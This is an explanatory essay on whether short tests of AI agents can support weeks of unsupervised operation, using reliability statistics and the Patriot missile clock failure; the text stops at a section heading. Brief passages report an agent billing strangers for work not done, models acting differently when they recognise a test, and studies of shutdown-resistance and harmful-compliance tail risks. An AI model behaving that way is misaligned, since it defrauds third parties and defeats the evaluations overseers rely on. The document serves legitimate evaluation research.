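# Evidence for trusting weeks of unsupervised AI operation from short tests

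## Passing a short test and running for weeks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and read the results. Developers mostly check agents with short tests, each of which covers one set situation from a clean start. Operators increasingly leave the same agents running unsupervised for days, and some would like to leave them for weeks. Well before language models existed, engineers had to decide whether good results in short tests could justify a long run. One of the best-documented cases of a wrong decision comes from air defence.

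### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery (a radar, a control computer and a set of interceptor missiles) was defending the air base there but never engaged the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to software. It found that the battery had been running continuously for over 100 hours, and by then its time calculation was off by about a third of a second.

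The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second since startup. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into a real number, but its 24-bit registers couldn't hold all the digits, so it lost roughly a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The radar looked for the missile only inside a small predicted area, the range gate. As the time error grew, the range gate shifted away from the missile.

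| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target lay outside the gate. The fault was always present, but in the first hour it caused an error of only seven metres, which did no harm. A tester who ran a thousand one-hour tests, switching the battery off after each, would have logged ten times the running time at Dhahran without seeing the fault lose a target.

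The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move often, operating for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army generally put the batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds flying at about Mach 5.

The Army received a warning on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. US commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared a shutdown. Army officials assumed that such long runs were atypical. They released corrected software five days later, but they did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking altogether. That happens at a shift of 50 percent, which the system would reach after 20 hours if the shift grew in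 proportion to running time. A message on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" but did not give a number of hours. Turning the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late. The first endurance test that GAO records came afterwards and was meant to find out whether long runs caused any other problems.

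### Terms, and an example

Suppose an operator wants to leave an AI agent in charge of a company's servers for three weeks (504 hours). The operator offers as evidence 1,000 one-hour tests, all of which the agent passed.

Each of those trials is a scenario test, which briefly tests an AI system in one set situation, starts fresh and is scored on its own. The three weeks would be an unsupervised run, a continuous stretch of operation in which no person checks, corrects or restarts the system. A step is one action by the system, such as a tool call or a message, that later actions may depend on. Exposure is the total operating time, or number of steps, in which failures could have appeared. Here it is 1,000 hours, almost twice the length of the proposed run.

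The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next hour or step, given no failure so far. It can differ between an agent that has just started and one in its third week, and the 1,000 tests covered only the first of the run's 504 hours.

Hour 300 of a run differs from hour one mostly in accumulated state, which is everything the run leaves behind that affects later steps, such as memory, files, context (the text available to the model when it chooses an action) and changes to the surroundings. In the Patriot, the state that mattered was a single growing number. An agent has much more state, by design. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the move from one-off tool use to agents with persistent workspaces, in which files, logs and reusable procedures carry over from one job to the next.

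Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* that a task lasting days outlasts the model's context window, the computer process it runs in, the time between a person's check-ins, and the time between failures of the parts it depends on. Anything that has to survive those breaks must be saved in files. In the team's ten-day trial at Salesforce, the agent had its context reset 47 times and resumed from its files each time. Notes from early in the trial changed its later behaviour, although the model stayed the same. For instance, when one of its worker sessions quit before the job it was watching had finished, a rule against doing so went into every later worker's instructions. The files are meant to carry lessons forward in this way, but they would have carried a mistaken rule forward too, and a scenario test that starts with empty files can't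 show that.

### Three clocks

"Three weeks" can mean hours elapsed, steps taken, or the time a person would need for the same work. These measures rise roughly together for a human employee, but not for an agent.

In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had a live phone app to promote, a bank account and a computer for 24 hours. It made 1,129 tool calls, or about 47 an hour. At that rate, a 504-hour run would involve about 23,700 tool calls, but agents may not keep up that rate. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with seven models over 72 hours. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for over 40 hours straight, leaving at most 32 hours of activity. While it slept, the risk from its own actions hardly grew, but risks that depend on elapsed time, such as a password expiring,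 grew as usual.

A team of agents running in parallel gets through more work in an hour than a single agent does. For that reason, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures the length of a run in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, rather than in elapsed time, which it treats as a mixture of model speed, waiting and overhead.

The third clock causes the most confusion because the best-known measure of AI agents uses it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, often 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A five-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects that reading and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people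 on the tasks they complete. The gap can be far wider. According to The Decoder, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, finished in one day a code migration that would have taken a team over two months.

If a "one-hour test" is a task that takes a person an hour, and the agent works four times as fast, the 1,000 tests amount to 250 hours of operation, less than half the length of the run they are supposed to support. For the example to work, each test must therefore be an hour of the agent running.

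Even on that reading, the hours do not amount to one long test. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could split them among many workers. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Such tests are scarce. METR's suite had about 230 tasks as of March 2026, none longer than 30 hours of human work (METR 2026), and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

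### How long agents run alone in late 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked in interactive sessions before it stopped or a user stepped in. At the start of the year, the median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures were soon out of date. By June, Amazon was telling its cloud customers that Claude Fable 5 could work for days at a time. In August, according to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), Wired reported that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent keeps working until someone puts it to sleep.

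The length of a run from the same month depends on how it is measured. Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof. The agents took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens to finish a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort at the same task, conceded in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents had finished first.

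Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes people occasionally commenting on priorities and giving some encouragement, but it mentions no mathematics from them beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project; in the successful one, they kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Lean also rejects any faulty proof, so a mistake could waste the agents' time but could not pass unnoticed into the finished result. Few jobs have such a check, and work on servers or bank accounts does not.

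Other long runs had more human contact than their length suggests. In the Salesforce trial, published in September, a person checked on the agent once a day, and the agent escalated 25 matters over the ten days. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes an "unattended" fleet of coding agents that starts work five times a day, but Holloran reviews and merges what they produce. Under the definition above, the fleet's work is a series of short runs with a check after each.

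The September experiment by Bottleneck Labs gave its agents much more latitude for three days, and one of them billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices immediately, so even here someone was available to correct the agents' mistakes. After the earlier 24-hour trial, the company had decided not to let the agent run longer. None of these cases comes close to three weeks of unsupervised operation.

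### Five assumptions

To get from the 1,000 passed tests to the 504-hour run, the operator has to assume five things.

1. The tests resemble the work. Messier work breaks this: METR builds its tasks to be self-contained and automatically scorable, and found that agents did worse on messier ones.
2. The hazard rate does not rise. Anything that wears out, fills up or gets harder with time breaks this, as the Patriot's clock did within a day.
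3. Nothing harmful accumulates. A false note in memory or a pile of leftover files is enough, and files piling up in memory did disable NASA's Spirit rover for a time on Mars in 2004.
4. The system behaves the same when tested. Test recognition breaks this: an agent that notices it is in a test, or wrongly believes so, may act differently from the way it acts at work.
5. Something other than a person can contain a failure. This breaks wherever the remedy depends on somebody noticing, as the one-minute restart did at Dhahran.

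The second and third overlap but are distinct. The hazard rate usually rises because of accumulation, but it can also rise because the world around the agent changes while the agent's own files stay in order. Harm can also accumulate while the chance of a new error stays constant. For example, an agent that sends one bad invoice an hour has a constant hazard rate, but after three weeks it has sent about 500 bad invoices.

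Experiments have only recently begun to test how far agents breach these assumptions in practice. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compare most agent tests to exams, scored in minutes or hours, while deployments may last weeks or months. They ran simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with identical rules and starting conditions but a different model in each town. In one town all ten agents survived without a recorded crime, while in another all ten were dead within four days. Akkil and colleagues conclude that isolated test results cannot yet be applied to deployed agents with confidence. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to. Because each town used a different model, the different outcomes do not by themselves show that any model behaved differently than it had in short tests.

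Running 10,000 one-hour tests instead of 1,000 would not fix the problems with any of the five assumptions. It would only make the estimate of the first-hour hazard rate more precise. Even if all five held, a failure somewhere in 504 hours could be more likely than 1,000 passes out of 1,000 suggest.

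## What a record of passed tests can prove

A fairly unreliable agent can still have a perfect test record. An agent that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of passing all 1,000 one-hour tests, and a 40 percent chance of failing at some point in a three-week (504-hour) run. The operator needs to know how high the hazard rate could be before a perfect record becomes implausible.

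### The limit after zero failures

Suppose all five assumptions hold. The hazard rate is then a constant, λ, and an hour in a test carries the same risk as an hour in the run. The chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on λ where that chance drops to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If a system completes T hours of tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is at most about 3/T per hour. If the rate were any higher, the tests would have turned up a failure more than 95 percent of the time. With T = 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.003 failures per hour. At that rate, the chance of finishing a 504-hour run without a failure is e^(−0.003 × 504), or about 22 percent. The test record therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of finishing such a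 run is at least about 22 percent.

For a run of s hours, the guaranteed chance is 0.05^(s/T), so only the ratio of run length to test exposure matters. The operator can count hours, steps or tokens, as long as the agent works at the same pace in the tests and in the run. If the agent takes twice as many steps per hour in the run, the operator needs twice as many test hours for the same guarantee. A single failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the limit on the failure rate from about 3/T to 4.7/T and cut the guaranteed chance to 9 percent.

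The same formula gives the testing that an operator would need for a stronger claim.

| Chance of finishing 504 hours without failure (95% confidence) | Failure-free hours needed | Equivalent in full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,200 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 14,300 | 28 |
| 95% | 29,400 | 58 |
| 99% | 150,000 | 298 |
| 99.9% | 1,510,000 | 2,994 |

A single agent would need 17 years to collect 150,000 hours. The hours must also all come from the same system. Strictly speaking, a new version of the model or a repair after a failed test restarts the count, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

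People who test agents already use this arithmetic. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which plans a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, applies the 3/n rule and estimates that it needs a few hundred runs per configuration to show that an agent does damage in under 1 percent of runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) accepts 90 percent confidence and a 5 percent failure rate, so it needs only about 45 clean episodes. Both count whole trials, so the length of a trial limits what the results can show. Three hundred clean one-hour trials support a claim about the next one-hour trial, but extending that claim to three weeks requires a constant hazard rate (the next section covers rates that change).

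### Averaging over what the rate might be

The 22 percent figure uses the worst rate that the record has not ruled out. An operator deciding whether to start the run may prefer a single probability that accounts for all possible rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived one with Bayes' theorem. They start from a prior, a distribution describing an observer's beliefs about λ before testing. They then reweight each rate by how well it predicts the record, and average the chance of survival over all the rates using these weights.

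With a flat prior, which gives every rate equal weight, the steps are short. After T failure-free hours, the distribution of λ becomes T·e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λs), the chance of surviving a further s hours, over that distribution gives

chance of surviving s more hours = T/(T + s)

For the operator, the chance is 1,000/1,504, or about 66 percent. When s equals T, the chance is one half, so after a clean record of any length, there is an even chance that the next stretch of the same length will also be free of failures. A 99 percent chance of completing the 504-hour run without failure requires a record of about 50,000 failure-free hours, a third of the figure in the table.

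Both methods give the same upper limit on the rate, since under the flat prior there is also a 5 percent chance that λ exceeds 3/T. The 22 percent is the chance of survival if λ equals that limit, while the 66 percent is an average over all rates, most of them much lower. A regulator who wants to be wrong about at most one in 20 bad systems would use the limit. Someone betting on this particular run would use the average, if they accept the prior.

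The result depends on the flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini call "rather unrealistic". Their general formula is ((b + T)/(b + T + s))^a, where a and b describe the observer's beliefs, and the flat prior sets a = 1 and b = 0. Changing a to one half, which gives more weight to lower failure rates, raises the operator's 66 percent to 82 percent with no new evidence. If b stays at zero and a approaches zero, the probability approaches 1. They note that this limit seems a natural way to express ignorance but gives no usable prediction when the record contains no failures.

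### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Some requirements are so strict that no feasible amount of testing could show they are met. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

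In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test software that must have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure for such software must be about ten billion hours, so testers who ran one copy until it failed would expect to wait over 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

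Testing can still take impractically long if programmers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large real systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

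The operator's problem is milder, because a 99 percent chance of finishing 504 hours requires a hazard rate of about 0.00002 per hour, well inside the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Testing to that level is expensive but possible. Their argument applies fully when the failure would be a catastrophe, or when many people do the same thing. If 10,000 operators each start a three-week run and want a 90 percent chance that none of the runs fails, they need about 143 million failure-free hours of testing.

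Butler and Finelli found that one kind of system avoids this problem, a system that rarely receives inputs in use but handles each one quickly in a test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. An agent that sleeps most of the time, as most did in Bottleneck Labs' three-day trial, is closer to this than a flight computer is, because a tester can skip the sleep with a simulated clock. A simulated clock doesn't shorten the test of an agent that works steadily.

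In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message of their earlier paper still held after two decades. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that with longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure for marking outputs right or wrong is reliable. They also argued that the limit on what can be shown about software depends on the system and on the evidence anyone can collect about it. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper that sets a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

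Their point about marking applies strongly to agents, since another language model often scores the work. If the scorer misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/T to 6/T, and the lower limit on the chance of finishing the 504-hour run drops from 22 percent to 5 percent.

### When tests do not match the work

A count of passed tests supports a prediction only if the tests cover similar kinds of inputs to real use, in similar proportions. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Language models make this harder because small changes in wording can have large effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often five models would comply with 309 harmful requests and with 25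 rewordings of each. Another model wrote the rewordings, which were not designed to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28 percent with the worst rewording. The model would almost certainly have passed a test that used only the original wording.

Scenario tests also differ from a long run in how much progress remains after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of this difference on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a clean record means the agent never completed the harmful task. The paper models such a task as k milestones that the agent must pass in order, with a chance p of passing each one per attempt. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, its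 chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B·p^k. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is roughly (B·p)^k/k!.

An agent with a 1 percent chance of passing each of four milestones has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within 100 attempts if each failure wipes out its progress. If it keeps its progress, the chance is almost 2 percent. In an example from the paper, testers start the agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails every time. They can then be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of passing all four is at most 1 percent over up to 169 attempts if failures wipe out progress, but over only ten attempts if they do not. An agent with persistent files is much closer to the second case.

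Even those figures rely on the assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in the run, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was from the testers' prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say their tests do not check this. The operator likewise cannot be sure from the agent's behavior in hour one how it will behave in hour 300.

### A thousand tests of one model

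The formula for zero failures treats every test as an independent chance for the agent to fail. But suppose the operator's 1,000 tests consist of 50 tasks repeated 20 times each, and the agent either always passes a given task or always fails it. The record then holds only 50 independent results, so the upper limit on the share of tasks that the agent fails is almost 6 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

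Published results often leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results reported by developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A reported failure rate of 0 percent without a total can't be used in such a formula at all, since it may be rounded.

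Repeated tasks are easy to correct for. Faults that all copies of a system share are harder to deal with, because they can make every copy fail in the same way at the same moment. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it has long made it hard to build reliable software from redundant parts. If three separately written programs vote on the answer, and each fails independently once in a million executions, the chance that two fail together is about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

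Copies of a single model have much more in common than those 27 programs did. An operator might save time by running 298 agents in parallel for the same three weeks, which would give the 150,000 hours that a 99 percent claim requires. But if the model's supplier changes something on day ten, or a bug depends on the date, all 298 runs are exposed to it at the same time. For causes of that kind, 298 simultaneous runs provide about as much evidence as one. Spreading the runs over a year would help with events tied to the calendar, but not with a flaw in the model itself.

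Longer testing is a poor way to find out whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions of a program that fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a more general way to measure what a clean record is worth. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, compares two hypotheses, that a system is unsafe and that it is acceptably safe. If a test would catch the unsafe system with probability q₁ and flag the safe one with probability q₀, then n independent clean results multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by

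((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n

Kaur uses this to defend large benchmarks against the charge that they are worthless. If an unsafe system would cause a harm in 1 percent of trials and a safe system would cause it in 0.5 percent, 458 clean results cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of ten. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, 520 clean results lower those odds by only about a quarter, and a single failure is stronger evidence than all 520 clean results.

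A fault like the Patriot's, which did no harm in the first hour, makes q₁ and q₀ equal in one-hour tests, so no number of these tests changes the odds. Test recognition can have a similar effect. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that one decision, and further tests add little evidence.

### What design evidence can add

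An operator can reasonably object that a count of clean hours ignores everything else known about the system. The prior in Bayes' theorem can include that knowledge, but the operator would need a great deal of it. To reach a 99 percent chance of finishing the 504-hour run after 1,000 clean hours, starting from a prior with a = 1, the operator would have to have been 98.98 percent sure before the first test, so the tests would have added almost nothing. In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer would have to give a system about a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before testing in order to give it an even chance after 1,000 clean hours.

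Littlewood and Strigini found limits to each of the usual sources of confidence in a system. If all n products of a development method have succeeded, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 percent after ten successes. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and software has no accepted measure of similarity. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the system itself. Combining a good track record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but they estimate that the gain is modest.

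These arguments apply poorly to language models. Gradual improvement builds trust when engineers change one part at a time and understand how each change affects the rest, but retraining a model can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The arguments apply better to the ordinary software around the model. Engineers can inspect a rule that blocks the model's payments above a set amount, and sometimes prove that it works, without understanding the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating safety functions into simple parts in this way.

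In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good engineering practice is mostly evidence that a fault is absent altogether, and gives little evidence of how often a fault that is present would cause a failure. They call the probability that no such fault exists the probability of perfection. If an operator has good grounds for being 90 percent sure that an agent has no way to reach the payment system, then the chance of avoiding an improper payment is at least 90 percent, whether the run lasts three weeks or three years. Over three years, the guarantee from 1,000 clean test hours would be practically zero. But the argument works only for narrow, well-defined failures, and a shorter run does not reduce the remaining 10 percent of doubt. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators' guidance in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical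 software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

So far each test has counted only as a pass or a fail, but some passes are closer to failure than others. Testers can measure how close, because a language model chooses its words at random from a probability distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet occurred in testing.

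"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" scores each query by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, though a single test would almost always count it as a pass. In a deployment with many queries, most of the risk comes from the few with the highest scores. The paper therefore examines how the highest score grows with the number of queries.

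The method has four steps.

1. Take a sample of queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

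The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For a wide class of distributions, the far tail takes a form (the Gumbel distribution) in which this relationship is close to linear, so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top 1 percent of queries begins at p = 0.000001 and the top 0.1 percent at p = 0.0001. That tenfold step shrinks −log p by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries. The forecast is about 0.017 for 100,000 queries and about 0.065 for a million, so a model that looked safe on 1,000 queries would have a query among the million that works about one time in 15.

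Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The team made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, most of the experiments scored the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which a program can read directly from the model. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and the team compared it with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores.

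| What the team forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The large misses involve very small probabilities, so the absolute errors are tiny, but they would matter to a developer who wants to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion. The method underestimated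 the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve, so it tends to err on the side of caution.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to practice, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to test for actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. In cases where no prompt had yet pushed the model over 50 percent, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The improvement is small, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not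 reflect what a model would do when free to act.

The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The study's deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than its test sets. The line is fitted to ten points, so it shifts with random variation in the sample.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Scoring queries by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation when the unwanted output appears once in 100,000 tries, and most of the work since then has tried to reduce it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful outputs from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighting corrects for the steering, so the estimate is correct on average. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling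 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Their brute-force results show that a model can pass a test once and still fail it over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once and set to always choose its most likely next word. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

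Importance sampling can become unstable or collapse if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful output that the original model would, because a few samples then receive enormous weights (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, which writes many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method copies partial responses that seem to be heading for the rare outcome, drops others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. For one story prompt, a million ordinary samples put the chance of a toxic ending at 1.24 in 100,000. Averaged over 40 repetitions, the best versions of the new method came within a few percent of that figure using about 14,000 samples per estimate, but single estimates varied by more than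 the probability itself.

To estimate still smaller probabilities, researchers have had to simplify the problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for whether a very small model, with one to four layers, picks one particular token. They found that the best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. A method that tends to overestimate does best when underestimates are much worse, and their own method often does best when both errors are equally bad.

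### Failures that need a long history

All of these methods estimate the chance of a bad output given a prompt that the researchers already have. In a long run, the agent's accumulated state at hour 300 serves as the prompt. Jones and colleagues can forecast behavior on 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 because both sets come from the same source. An operator who has only one-hour tests has no hour-300 states to score, and can get them only by running agents for 300 hours.

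Angell and colleagues expect their method to extend to conversations with many turns, given a simulator for the user's replies. But the weights multiply from turn to turn. Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial involved 1,129 tool calls. Counting each call as a step, if the mismatch between the safe and unsafe versions adds 1 percent to the relative variance at each step, and the steps are independent, the estimate needs roughly 75,000 times as many samples as it would with no mismatch. A three-week run could have 20 times as many steps.

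Copying promising partial runs, as Liu and colleagues do with partial responses, looks better suited to the problem because it can start from saved states. A tester can copy an agent's files and virtual machine, but not the outside parties it deals with, such as customers or a bank. The method also needs an early signal of which runs are heading towards failure. When Liu and colleagues grouped partial responses at random, 91 percent of the attempts found no toxic story. The model's internal activity gave a usable signal for a response of a few dozen words, but nobody has shown a comparable signal for a failure that builds up over two weeks.

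Multiplying each step's average success rate can also misestimate the chance that a whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the calculation needs each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, which can differ a lot from the step's average. If success at one step makes success at the next more likely, multiplying the averages gives too low an estimate. Measuring the difference takes labelled records of real runs, and fewer of these remain free of errors as the runs get longer, so the data are scarcest for the hours the operator knows least about.

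## How the risk of failure changes as a run goes on

The operator's 22 percent guarantee for the 504-hour run assumes a constant hazard rate. The same 1,000 passed one-hour tests support a much stronger guarantee if the hazard rate falls as a run goes on, and may support almost no guarantee if it rises.

### Compounding

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and any wrong step ruins the job, its chance of getting through n steps is

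r^n

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right finishes a ten-step job 90 percent of the time but a 100-step job only 37 percent. If the operator's three-week run has about 23,700 steps, an agent that gets 99.99 percent of steps right has a 9 percent chance of finishing it. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 225,000 steps.

The formula also assumes a constant hazard rate, but per step instead of per hour. It overestimates the risk for agents that recover from mistakes. For example, a coding agent that types a wrong command usually sees an error message and tries again. The formula underestimates the risk if an unnoticed mistake makes later steps harder, because r then drops as the run goes on.

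### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad such a drop could get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They studied systems that learn by copying an expert, such as a program that learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. A good driver seldom drifts to the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back. Once the program drifts there, it has little training to draw on and is more likely to make another mistake.

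Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have met. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. A first error at step t of a T-step run then results in T − t + 1 mistakes. The average is about εT²/2 mistakes when errors are rare, so a run twice as long can have four times as many. With ε = 0.001, the program would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and one in 1,000 steps if errors didn't lead to further errors. In the worst case, it would average about five in 100 steps and about 370 in 1,000.

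This is an upper limit, and later work has narrowed the conditions under which a learner comes near it. In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a training method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections too. If the expert could recover from any single error with a limited loss of performance, mistakes grow only in proportion to T. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that even plain copying can avoid the extra penalty for length. Under their conditions, which include a cap on the total reward for a run, a learner needs no more demonstrations for a long run than for a short one. However, each demonstration has to be as long as the run, and no one has a collection of three-week demonstrations.

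Developers train language models partly to copy human text and partly by trial and error on tasks. Like DAgger, trial and error puts a model in situations that its own mistakes created, so the worst case seems unlikely for runs about as long as the training tasks. This is weak evidence about hour 300 of a run, when the agent is working from accumulated state that a training task of a few hours never produces.

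### How METR measures time horizons

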